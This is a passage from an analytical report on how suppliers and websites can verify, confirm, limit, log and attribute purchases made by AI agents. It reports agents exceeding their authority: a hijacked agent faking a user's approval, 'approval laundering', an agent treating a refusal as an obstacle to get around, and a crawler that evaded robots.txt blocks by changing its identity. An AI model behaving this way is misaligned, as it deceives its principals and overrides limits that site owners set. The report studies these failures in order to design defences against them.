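Stock exchanges avoid most questions about knowledge and intent. US exchanges have similar rules for cancelling a *clearly erroneous* trade, meaning one with an obvious error in a term such as the price or the number of shares. An official compares the trade's price *P* with a reference price *R*, usually that of the last trade before it. The trade is eligible for cancellation if the difference reaches a percentage *t* fixed in advance:

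|*P* − *R*| / *R* ≥ *t*

The standard thresholds, under the rules in force since 2022, are as follows:

| Reference price | Threshold outside regular hours | Threshold in regular hours, where review still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 20% | 10% |
| Above $25 and up to $50 | 10% | 5% |
| Above $50 | 6% | 3% |

If a share last traded at $100 and somebody buys it at $107 in the evening, the 7% difference makes the trade eligible for review. At $105 the trade stands, even if the buyer's software has obviously failed. A trader normally has 30 minutes from the trade to request a review, and officials generally decide within another 30. By the same formula, B2C2's trades were about 24,900% away from the market price.

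Exchanges now prevent most such trades during regular hours instead of cancelling them. They calculate a band around the average price of the past five minutes, typically 5% either way for larger companies' shares and 10% for others, and block trades outside it. They therefore cancel regular-hours trades mostly when the bands didn't apply or a system failed to enforce them.

These rules are quick and predictable, but they can be hard on somebody whose mistake stays below the threshold. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Nobody doubted that the software had malfunctioned. But because the episode affected so many shares, the exchanges used a higher threshold of 30% and cancelled trades in only six of the roughly 150 shares involved.

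The rules also depend on conditions that an office-supply purchase lacks. Shares have a public reference price that changes by the second, but nobody publishes one for a year-long contract with renewal terms. Both sides of a share trade have agreed to the exchange's rules, and the exchange can cancel the trade before shares and money change hands. A 30-minute limit suits traders watching their screens, but the office manager might be asleep for eight hours after her agent places an order.

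### When the code allowed it

Some blockchain services have no official who can cancel a transaction. People who profited from flaws in these services have therefore argued that whatever the code permits is allowed.

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending service that ran as a program on the Solana blockchain. He traded with himself through two accounts, giving one a large bet on the price of Mango's own token. He then bought the token elsewhere, driving its price up more than tenfold within an hour. Mango's software valued his bet at the new price and let him borrow other people's cryptocurrency against it. The token's price then collapsed, leaving the loans without adequate collateral.

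Eisenberg said publicly that he had been "using the protocol as designed", even if its developers had not anticipated the consequences. He later returned about $67 million. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, but the trial judge overturned the verdict in May 2025. The judge set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that he had told Mango anything false. Mango had no terms of use, no rule against manipulating prices and no requirement that borrowers promise to repay.

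The ruling gave only limited support to the "code allowed it" defence. The judge overturned the commodities convictions for reasons unrelated to the code and did not decide that Eisenberg had a right to the money. The missing rules did matter to the wire fraud charge, because Mango's developers had put all the service's limits into software. When the software accepted a transaction, prosecutors had no separate written limit they could show he had broken.

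An earlier dispute was resolved outside court. In June 2016 somebody exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and diverted about 3.6 million ether. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an anonymous letter that the code permitted this and that the ether was theirs. Most Ethereum users then adopted modified software that returned the ether to the investors. This was possible because enough people agreed on what the program should have done.

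### Which test could a protocol support?

An agent protocol can't decide a lawsuit, but it could carry the facts that each of these tests needs:

| Test | Who uses it | Data that a protocol could carry | Main weakness when nobody foresaw the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective deviation | Stock exchanges, and in a looser form Mance | Price, quantity, time and a reference value | The odd feature may be one that nobody measures |
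| The other party's knowledge | Article 8 of the Model Law | Conditions and warnings the other party received, with proof of receipt | The other party may also be software |
| The programmer's knowledge | The majority in Quoine's case | Dated versions of prompts, settings and test results | There may be no relevant knowledge to find |
| Prior agreed limits | Article 7 of the Model Law, exchange rules, terms of service | Signed limits and an agreed procedure for exceptions | The limits may not cover the action |

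Objective deviation is the easiest to automate, because ordinary software can compare two numbers. It would catch forty cartons instead of four. It would miss the paper plan, since $480 is the normal price and within the firm's usual monthly spending. The plan's unusual feature is the length of the commitment, which the software would catch only if someone had thought to measure it.

The programmer's knowledge is the hardest to support with data. An operator can keep every version of its prompt, but the supplier never sees those records, and they would mostly show that nobody had considered the plan. However, if the operator's own tests had shown the agent signing long contracts and the operator had kept using it, the operator could hardly claim under article 8 that it couldn't have expected the order.

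Limits agreed in advance give the clearest answer where they exist. Courts have long held that if a principal leads outsiders to believe that a human agent has authority, private instructions to the agent don't protect the principal. A court might treat an access token similarly. The supplier sees `orders:create` and has some reason to rely on it, but doesn't see the firm's instruction to spend the money only when the office needs paper. If the firm sent the supplier a signed condition such as "no recurring commitments", the supplier would find it much harder to argue that it had reasonably relied on the order.

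In business sales, the parties could also agree on what happens when the limits don't cover an action. For example, the firm and the supplier could let either side cancel an order above twice the usual quantity, or any contract longer than a month, until the end of the next working day. The European Law Institute, a research body that drafts model rules, is working on standard terms for automated contracting between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft published in May, which the institute has not yet approved.

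For actions that the limits don't cover, the best supplement to them is probably a test of what the other party knew, because a judge can consider facts that nobody turned into a rule. But the supplier may also use software to handle orders, in which case no employee may have known about the order. The court would then have to decide what the supplier should have known from its records. Data from the firm would help the court decide, but would also make it easier for the firm to escape the contract. A supplier might therefore prefer not to receive the firm's purchase history or the reason for an order, unless the law also holds it responsible for what it could easily have found out.

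## What a receiving system can check, limit and record

Suppose the firm has bought about $180 of paper a month for three years, always as single orders. At 10:08 one morning, its agent orders the paper plan, twelve monthly deliveries at $480 each. The order is technically valid but unlike the firm's past orders, and the supplier's software has to respond to it.

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends that a service check any evidence an agent brings of who runs it and what its owner allowed, and keep a record. Before allowing an action with serious consequences, the service should also limit it with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation, a receipt or a way to undo it. These limits work even when an agent brings no evidence, for instance because it is using an office manager's own browser.

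He also doubts that any single badge will make an agent trustworthy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A supplier that relaxed its limits for certified agents could attract the operators it most needs to watch.

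### Six responses to one order

The supplier can do more than accept or refuse:

| Response | What happens to the plan | Cost if the firm wanted it | Cost if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | The contract starts and the first delivery leaves | None | $5,280 of further deliveries, or a dispute |
| Cap | The supplier ships $480 of paper and leaves the other eleven deliveries unconfirmed | Somebody has to confirm the rest | $480 of surplus paper |
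| Delay | The order waits until the next working day | A day's wait | None, if somebody notices in time |
| Ask the principal | The office manager sees the terms and decides | An interruption | None, if she reads them |
| Refuse with a reason | The agent learns that it can place single orders only | A second attempt or a lost sale | None |
| Reverse later | The contract starts, but she can cancel within 14 days | None | Return shipping and her time |

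A cap is useful here only if it applies to the whole commitment, because the first delivery is within the firm's limit but the $5,760 total isn't. The supplier would also have to state in its terms beforehand that it treats unconfirmed plan orders as single orders, since the agent asked for twelve deliveries.

A refusal is more useful when the agent can work out from the stated reason what to do next. Blackburn and colleagues distinguish a "hold", for missing or outdated evidence, from a "reject", for a request outside the agent's authority, and a "prohibit", for a request that the law or an emergency rule forbids. Returning with more evidence makes sense only after a hold. But a detailed reason also helps a thief find the limit, and an agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle, as OpenAI's agent did at the Medicare portal. The supplier can safely say that contracts longer than a month need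 confirmation, but it shouldn't reveal the score at which its fraud software reacts.

Whether to ask depends on what a mistake would cost. Write *p* for the chance that the customer would reject the order, *h* for the chance that she notices the problem when asked, *L* for the loss she would avoid and *C* for the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *h* × *L* > *C*

With invented values of 1% for *p*, 50% for *h* and $2 for *C*, asking about the plan saves an expected 0.01 × 0.5 × $5,280 = $26.40, well above $2. Asking about an ordinary $180 order saves an expected 90 cents, so the supplier shouldn't ask her about it. This assumes that the supplier cares about the firm's loss. If it keeps the profit from unwanted plans and the law doesn't make it pay, it has little reason to ask.

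### Asking through a separate channel

The easiest way to get the office manager's approval is to have the agent ask for it. The agent shows her a box, she clicks "Yes", and it passes on her answer. Kasselman and colleagues forbid agents from treating this click alone as authorisation. The confirmation has to lead to a grant from the authorisation server before the agent goes ahead. The rule makes sense for the supplier, because the agent's own program displays the box and reports the click. A hijacked agent could show her a $180 order and report that she approved the plan, or report her approval without showing her anything.

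For this *step-up confirmation* they suggest Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID protocol that reaches the user outside the agent's interface. For the paper plan it could work like this:

1. The ordering API turns the order down and replies that it needs fresh approval.
2. The agent, as the OAuth client, sends a CIBA request to the supplier's authorisation server.
3. The server sends a notification to an authenticator app on the office manager's phone.
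4. She approves or denies the request there, without giving the agent her login.
5. If she approves, the server issues a token that covers the plan, and the agent submits the order again.

The second step is awkward because the supplier has the doubt, but under CIBA the agent has to send the confirmation request. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly when somebody needs the user's confirmation mid-task, and that engineers may have to design something further. If the agent never sends the request, the order stays refused, but the office manager doesn't find out that her agent tried to sign a year's contract. If she takes three hours to answer, the agent may have already bought paper elsewhere. The supplier can avoid both problems by contacting her itself, using the details on her account rather than any the agent supplies.

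The agent must also be unable to use the separate channel. If it reads the office manager's email, it can open a confirmation link and approve its own order. Loosemore points out that some agents act inside a user's phone apps with the permissions the phone already has, so even a notification may reach the agent first. A fingerprint check or a hardware key that the manager has to touch is much harder for software to get past.

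The order carried out must also be the one she approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", in which the agent carries out a different action from the one the user approved. Blackburn and colleagues guard against this much as AP2 does, by tying her approval to a hash of the exact transaction. She must herself be authorized to make the purchase. Her approval covers only that purchase and doesn't widen the agent's standing grant, so a second plan next week would need a second approval.

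### How closely people read prompts

The value of asking depends heavily on *h*, and most of the evidence on *h* comes from coding agents. The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its own coding tool. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

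In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone is little evidence of whether they read the prompts, because most of the commands probably deserve approval. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read the plans, though they may reject them for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a careless click. The classifier also runs on the agent's side, where it can compare an action with what the user asked for. A paper supplier can't use it and can't tell whether a customer has switched it on.

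People did much better in a smaller study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Yan's figures imply these results:

| How the agent got permission | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
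|---|---|
| A person reviewed every action | About 40% |
| A model reviewed every action | About 46% |
| The person set rules in advance | About 60% |

The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

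Participants stopped more than half of the unrequested actions when they reviewed every action, but they had practised on examples, and more than a third of the actions they saw were unrequested. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a long session and didn't know what the study was measuring. An office manager is in a position closer to the testers', since she may see one bad order in a thousand, though she might take more care because she would be spending her own firm's money.

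Smaller studies suggest why people stop reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and traced 105 partly to failures of user review. In 80, users had let the agent approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, often because it showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust, so a supplier shouldn't treat nine quick approvals as a reason to skip approval for the tenth order.

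The supplier can write a better prompt than most coding tools, because it knows what the order will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Here that would be "Approve orders:create, $480?" The supplier could instead write "12 monthly deliveries, $5,760 in total, renews for another year unless you cancel." It could add that four cartons arrived last week, which might remind her that the cupboard is full. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action.

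### Honest orders that an alarm stops

If the supplier can't ask about every order, it needs a way to pick out the ones that look unusual. An *anomaly detector* is software that flags them by comparing each order with earlier ones. Its usefulness depends on how rare bad orders are.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The supplier receives 100,000 orders a month from agents, and customers would reject 100 of them if they knew the facts. The detector flags 90% of the bad orders and 2% of the honest ones:

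| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad orders | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest orders | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

The supplier stops about 22 honest orders for each bad one it catches. In general, if *b* is the share of orders that are bad, *d* the share of bad orders flagged and *f* the share of honest orders flagged, the number of honest orders stopped per bad one is

*f*(1 − *b*) / (*d* × *b*) = (0.02 × 0.999) / (0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 22

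Refusing every flagged order would therefore turn away nearly 2,000 honest orders. Asking customers to confirm flagged orders is less disruptive but may stop few of the bad ones. If customers noticed problems at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, the supplier would send 2,088 prompts and stop 12 of the 100 bad orders. At 60%, roughly the rate in Yan's study when people reviewed everything, it would stop 54. Nearly all the prompts would be for orders the customers wanted, which teaches people to click "Yes".

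A more selective detector that flagged only 0.2% of honest orders would lower the ratio to about two to one. But honest customers sometimes place unusual orders, such as when they move to a bigger office, and an operator that changes its agent's model may change every customer's buying pattern at once. A thief can also avoid detection by placing orders that look ordinary.

A much larger share of the same detector's flags are correct when many agents fail together. Suppose a badly worded price list misleads one agent in 20 on a single day. The supplier would then stop fewer than one honest order for every two bad ones, and it would see more than 200 flags that day instead of the usual 70 or so. The supplier should therefore monitor the total number of flags as well as the individual orders, and if the total rises suddenly, it should check its own price list before blaming any customer.

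### Cutting off access after the grant

Sometimes the receiving system gets a warning from another system. At 10:05 the firm discovers that somebody has copied its agent's key, but the agent's token is valid until 10:50. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF), which South suggested for revoking delegated grants, lets the firm's identity system send the supplier a message about the copied key. Two companion standards define what these messages can report. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions and access, and Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers security problems with accounts.

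Kasselman and colleagues let any participant subscribe to these signals. When the supplier learns that the firm has revoked the session, it should end the agent's sessions and discard its stored tokens. After a less definite warning, such as a raised risk level, it could reduce the agent's permissions or require a new token with tighter limits. It must stop relying on earlier decisions that the signal has invalidated.

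In the example, this closes a 45-minute gap, but it doesn't cancel the order that the supplier accepted at 10:04. It also doesn't help with the paper plan if the agent is working normally, because nobody has noticed anything to report. False alarms could become more harmful, since a mistaken warning might stop the firm's agent at every subscribed supplier at once.

The supplier can also check for itself instead of waiting for a message. In the design by Blackburn and colleagues, a service may rely on a stored copy of an agent's status only while

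current time − time of the copy ≤ the maximum permitted age

The maximum age of a copy depends on the risk. For example, if the limit for routine purchases were 15 minutes, an eight-minute-old copy would be recent enough for the usual $180 order. A new payee, a large amount or an irreversible payment requires a live check.

### Checks at the moment of commitment

Blackburn and colleagues call their design the Authority Protocol. Much can change between an approval and a payment, so it places the decisive check at the last possible moment. An ordinary $180 paper order would go through it as follows:

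1. The agent proposes the payment using a session credential that can't itself move money.
2. The control system writes the payer, payee, amount, invoice and other details in a fixed format and computes a hash.
3. It checks the agent's authority and the supporting evidence, then reserves $180 of the monthly budget.
4. If the rules require a person's approval, she approves that hash, and the system repeats its checks afterwards.
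5. The system issues a credential for this one payment. It works once and expires within seconds or minutes.
6. The payment service recomputes the hash from the instruction it is about to send. If the hashes match, it uses up the credential and sends the money.

The reservation in step 3 comes before the request for approval, so no other order can take the money while she is deciding.

This protects the payment, but the paper plan binds the firm earlier, when the supplier accepts the order. The $480 payment would pass every check. The details required in the hash include an amount and a reference to the purpose or invoice, but no separate entry for future obligations. To catch the plan, the firm and the supplier would have to run the check at acceptance and enter the full $5,760 as the amount.

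Blackburn and colleagues report no tests of the protocol, but they list what it can't prevent. A person with proper authority may believe a false invoice, or an attacker may take over the agent's program while the program can still use the agent's key.

### Receipts and time to undo

A receipt should go to the principal, not only to her agent, so that she learns what the agent did while she can still object. Loosemore wants the person to receive it so that she can see, stop and challenge what software did in her name. For the plan, the receipt should state the total commitment, the approval the supplier relied on and how to cancel.

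An undo period helps with the detector's weaknesses. The supplier can start every plan immediately and let customers cancel within 14 days, so no honest customer has to wait. Customers can also cancel the ten bad orders that the detector missed. The office manager still has to notice the bad order, but she has two weeks, and a delivery of $480 worth of paper is hard to overlook.

Chan and colleagues call such arrangements *rollbacks* and describe their drawbacks. A merchant can't predict demand well if customers cancel at widely varying rates. Easy reversal also creates *moral hazard*, where people take less care because somebody else pays for their mistakes. A firm that can return anything for free has less reason to supervise its agent. Chan and colleagues suggest addressing this with insurance that requires the user to pay premiums or part of the loss. A $25 return fee on a paper order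 would have a similar effect.

They also suggest that two parties could agree to reverse a trade if an independent third party finds that one agent hijacked the other. That would protect the supplier from customers who merely changed their minds, but the third party would have to inspect the agents' records to decide.

Some actions can't be undone. For example, a clinic can't retrieve a medical record it has sent to the wrong person. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable and, if it isn't, give a stronger warning or require extra confirmation. By that rule, the supplier would mostly rely on undo periods, while the clinic would have to ask first.

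### What a log has to connect

If the office manager disputes the plan four months later, an ordinary server log will show that account 4417 ordered it at 10:08. Kasselman and colleagues require more. Their minimum audit record includes:

- the agent and the user it acted for
- the service, the requested action and the decision
- the time and an identifier for the transaction
- any assessment of the agent's software or risk that influenced the decision
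- any later revocation or other remedy, and its cause

Even this would not include her instruction to keep the office stocked.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an IETF draft, set out to connect the instruction with everything that followed. They propose four types of record:

| Record | What it captures | Entry for the paper plan |
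|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, approvals and refusals | "Keep the office stocked, up to $500 a month" |
| Delegation | One party passing authority to another | The purchasing agent lets a checkout agent order paper until 10:10 |
| Authorisation transition | Any change in what the agent may do | The agent gains permission to place orders at 10:00 and loses it at 10:20 |
| Action | What happened at the service | The supplier accepts an order for 12 deliveries at 10:08 |

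The office manager's software records her instruction, the agents record their decisions and handovers, and the supplier records the order. Each request carries a shared identifier and a reference to the preceding event, so an auditor can later trace the order back to the instruction. The authorisation records also show what the agent was allowed to do at 10:08, even if the firm revoked its permission soon afterwards.

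Kuehlewind and Birkholz don't trust the agent's account of itself, so they want the supplier to record the request as it arrived. If the agent recorded "paper, $480" and the supplier recorded "annual plan, 12 × $480", the auditor has found the point where the agent may have misunderstood the offer. If both recorded the plan, the auditor can look for an approval between the instruction and the order, and may find that nobody asked for one.

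Such a trail can reveal a lot about the firm, because anyone who sees the common identifier at several services can connect the agent's activities there. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it, or using a different identifier for each service. The parties can also register only a hash of a conversation and keep the text private until a dispute arises, although the registration still reveals that something took place at that time.

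The draft is an early one. It lists eleven specifications that engineers could still write, including the record formats themselves.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

Both audit proposals rely on logs that expose later changes. A simple way to build one is to include the previous hash in each new one:

*h*ₙ = Hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, record *n*)

If the supplier alters record 5, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone outside the supplier who kept a copy of *h*₉ can detect the alteration. If no one outside has a copy, the supplier can recalculate the whole chain and present the new version as the original.

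Kuehlewind and Birkholz therefore have the parties register important records with a *transparency log*, a service that only adds entries and issues a receipt for each. To avoid depending on a single log, they suggest registering the same record with several and comparing them. Device attestation can show what software a device was running when it produced a record.

With a receipt, an auditor can prove that a record existed in this form when the log accepted it and that nobody has changed it since. The receipt doesn't prove that the record is true or complete. The supplier could register an accurate copy of the order and leave out that its page showed the renewal terms in pale grey at the bottom, and the log can't show that something is missing if nobody entered it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened,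 or with operators who all collude. The architecture also can't establish whether the model behind the agent was pursuing the right goal.

Independent records reduce the first two problems. If the agent's software saved the page it read, the firm can show the pale grey text. This works only if the firm also registered its copy at the time. Otherwise, the supplier can claim the firm made it up later.

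### Finding who is responsible

An intact log may still lead only to a key or an account. Participants at a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) warned of a "traceability crisis", in which agents work across many tools and organisations without a stable identity or a clear link to whoever runs them. The paper supplier can at least bill the firm, but the operator of a public portal, which anyone can visit, may have nobody to contact.

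Chan and colleagues use the term *agent infrastructure* for shared systems outside the agent that attribute its actions, shape its dealings with others, and detect and repair harm. For attribution, they propose *identity binding*, which verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent. An intermediary could keep the identity private and disclose it only when someone has a legitimate reason to ask, much as Internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. This protects ordinary users' privacy, but a leak or a loose disclosure policy could still expose them.

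Chan and colleagues also want the services that deal with agents to report incidents, because an agent's developer often can't see the agent's effects elsewhere. If 200 firms use the same purchasing agent and it signs them all up for plans they don't want, each office manager sees one odd contract, while the supplier sees all 200. Companies may hesitate to publish such failures, so they point to the confidential reporting systems used in aviation. A reporting system would also have to filter out false reports, which agents themselves could write in large numbers. With a reliable report, the developer could correct the agent for every customer, including those who use other suppliers.

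## Whether services may require agents to identify themselves

Services could trace bad orders more easily if every agent's requests named its operator, and some services want to require this for access. Amazon demanded that Perplexity do this for the shopping assistant in the Comet browser. The appeals court based its ruling in their dispute on who had accessed Amazon's computers, not on whether such a demand is reasonable.

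Asking an agent to identify itself can mean asking it to disclose that software is in control, name the company that runs it, or name the user. What the service does with the answer is a separate question. The paper supplier could ask agents for a label and still serve them like anyone else, or it could use the label to turn them away. Amazon wanted both the label and the right to refuse. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) told Perplexity to stop presenting Comet as Google Chrome, identify its agents openly, and respect whatever Amazon then decided about them.

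### What sites want from a label

Kaba's letter gives some practical reasons for labeling agents. In late 2024, he writes, Perplexity bought goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, which could make returns difficult. He also cites reports that hostile web pages could hijack Comet's assistant. If a site learned of such a flaw, it could use labels to find the affected sessions and suspend only those. Without labels, Amazon had to trace Comet's activity at its own expense.

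The complaint that Comet gives customers a worse shopping experience is weaker, because those customers chose to use it. Amazon's chief executive has made the same complaint about shopping agents in general, saying that their prices and delivery estimates are often wrong. But CX Dive also quotes him as saying that he expects to find ways to partner with them.

Publishers depend even more on distinguishing people from software. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, supported Amazon in court. Advertisers pay to reach people, and a publisher earns a commission on a recommended product only if a person follows the link and buys it. An agent that reads the article and passes on a summary uses the publisher's work without earning the publisher either kind of income.

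A label can also benefit the agent. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes agents registering with card networks. The paper supplier could give a registered agent a higher order limit or let it pay by invoice. Offering either to every anonymous visitor would be unwise.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines. The comparison works if Perplexity is a business intermediary between Amazon and the customer. Perplexity says it has only supplied the customer with a tool.

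### The browser as the user's agent

Web standards have long called a browser a "user agent". People don't need a shop's permission to use Firefox, enlarge the text or have a screen reader speak the page aloud. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that Perplexity argued on appeal that its shopping agent acts no differently from a person using a browser. If that's right, the agent should have the same access as its user, and the shop should not ask whether a customer is using one.

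The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, argues in a court brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), that sites should not have a legal veto over the tools people use to visit them. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also signed the brief. In 2020, Facebook threatened the developers of an alternative browser because the browser changed how Facebook looked to its users. EFF warns that the same reasoning would let sites forbid password managers and screen readers.

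A shop also has commercial reasons to refuse a tool that compares its prices with those of other shops. EFF points out that Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, and cites an estimate that undermining airfare comparison services cost travellers $7.3 billion a year. Perplexity said Amazon objected to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

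Some research would fail if the software had to identify itself. In a brief, EFF describes how ProPublica used a program posing as an ordinary Amazon customer and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many buyers. A company that could recognise such a test could show it better results. The brief concerns liability under an anti-hacking law, so it doesn't show that services are always wrong to ask agents to identify themselves, but a universal rule would need an exception for tests like this one.

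Common browser practice also complicates Amazon's accusation of disguise. Comet is built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and other Chromium browsers also send Chrome's User-Agent string, partly so that sites don't serve them broken pages. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the disputed label would tell Amazon when a user had switched on the assistant and would let Amazon block it. That gave Perplexity an obvious reason to withhold the label.

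The browser argument seems right for reading public prices. It is weaker for purchases, because a screen reader presents the page and leaves the choice to the user, whereas an agent may choose the product and accept the terms. But the supplier has never asked whether the office manager placed an order herself or had a colleague do it. Its best reason to treat agents differently is that a fault in one widely used agent can cause the same mistake in hundreds of customers' orders on the same day.

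### Robots.txt and the limits of asking

Sites have been asking automated visitors to behave since 1994, when Martijn Koster devised the robots.txt file. A site publishes it at a fixed address, and a crawler (a program that fetches pages in bulk) is supposed to read it first:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

A site's operator can use a robots.txt file to ask a named program, such as ExampleBot, to stay away from the whole site. The program has to match the name to its own and comply, and nothing happens if it uses a different name. The IETF made the format a standard in 2022 as RFC 9309, which states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation.

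Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, tested whether Perplexity obeyed no-crawl directives. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues set up new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all automated visitors in robots.txt, and blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. Perplexity still gave detailed answers when they asked about the domains' contents. They attribute this to an undeclared crawler that presented itself as Chrome on a Mac and changed its network addresses when a site blocked it.

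Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity made 20 to 25 million declared requests a day and 3 to 6 million undeclared ones, which means about 11% to 23% of the total was undeclared. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped crawling.

Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's finding, arguing that fetching a page to answer a user's question isn't crawling and that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. The first objection is serious, because Koster designed robots.txt for programs that collect pages for their owner's purposes, and a person who asks for one page might reasonably expect to get it. But it doesn't explain why a fetcher acting for a user would need to change its name after a refusal.

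### Who decides which agents work

After the test, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the undeclared crawler to a blocking rule available to all its customers, including those on free plans. Site owners still choose whether to use the rule, but one company's judgement about one operator can take effect across many sites within hours, which is what people fear from mandatory credentials.

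Google had met the same fear in 2023, when some of its engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity. It would have worked roughly like this:

1. A website asks the visitor's browser for proof that it is running in a trustworthy environment.
2. The browser passes the request to an attester, which would probably be the maker of the operating system.
3. The attester checks the device and software and signs a verdict.
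4. The website verifies the signature and decides how to treat the visitor.

One purpose of Google's proposal was to help sites show advertisers that people were seeing their advertisements, which publishers also want now. Mozilla and other browser makers objected that sites could turn away any browser or operating system the attesters didn't recognise. The engineers had considered having attesters withhold the verdict for a small share of visits so that no site could require one, but then sites couldn't use verdicts to keep anyone out. Google abandoned the proposal that November.

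The proposal would also be a poor way to detect agents today. An agent built into an unmodified phone would pass the check because the device and software meet the attester's requirements.

The newer schemes check keys instead of devices, but someone still has to decide which keys to trust. To join Cloudflare's list of signed agents, an operator must fill in a form and meet Cloudflare's policy. The first four members were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Block's Goose. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the underlying signatures but objects that this design makes Cloudflare the arbiter and benefits its business.

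Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a simple registry format, a text file listing the web addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can host such a file, and a site can import several. For example, a site that distrusted Cloudflare's choices could instead use a university's list of research agents.

This makes leaving Cloudflare's list possible, though probably not common. The owner of a small shop is unlikely to compare registries, so a large network's default setting will often determine which agents the shop admits. A new agent could be on ten lists and still be turned away by most shops if they all use a different one. Open formats would help more if the large networks also admitted unlisted agents by default, with low limits, and published their reasons for removing anyone from their lists.

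### Proving less than a name

If each request carried its user's name, shops and publishers could combine their records of what she had read and bought. Several techniques reveal less, and each costs the supplier some ability to hold people to account:

| Technique | What the supplier learns | What it can no longer do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naming only the operator | Which company runs the agent | Single out one abusive user |
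| A different pseudonym at each site | That the same customer has come back | Sue her, or warn other suppliers |
| Proof of a single attribute | That she is over 18, say | Recognise her on the next visit |
| Several competing issuers | That one of them vouched for her | Keep out somebody who gets a second credential elsewhere |

Web Bot Auth takes the first approach. Amazon's AgentCore, a hosting platform for agents, plans to give each customer a separate key, so that sites can tell customers' agents apart without learning who the individual users are. A site can then complain to the right company, which has to work out which user was responsible. Users lose this anonymity when they run agents on their own laptops, because they are also the operators.

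A user's device can compute a pseudonym from the site's name and a secret stored on the device. The pseudonym is the same on every visit to that site, but different sites can't use it to match their records. On its own, it is a weak deterrent to abuse, since a user banned by the site can generate a new secret and get a new pseudonym.

*Personhood credentials*, which Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024, address that weakness. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and hasn't already received a credential from it, perhaps by looking at her passport or meeting her. She can then prove to a site that she holds a credential and get a single pseudonym there, without revealing who she is. If the site bans that pseudonym, she can't simply make another. If the site accepts five issuers, however, she might get a credential from each and still have a usable pseudonym after four bans.

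These credentials don't prove that a person is at the keyboard, because the holder can let an agent use them. They are better at limiting how much one person's agents can do. If the supplier allows ten orders a day per credential, a thousand copies of one person's agent still get only ten orders between them.

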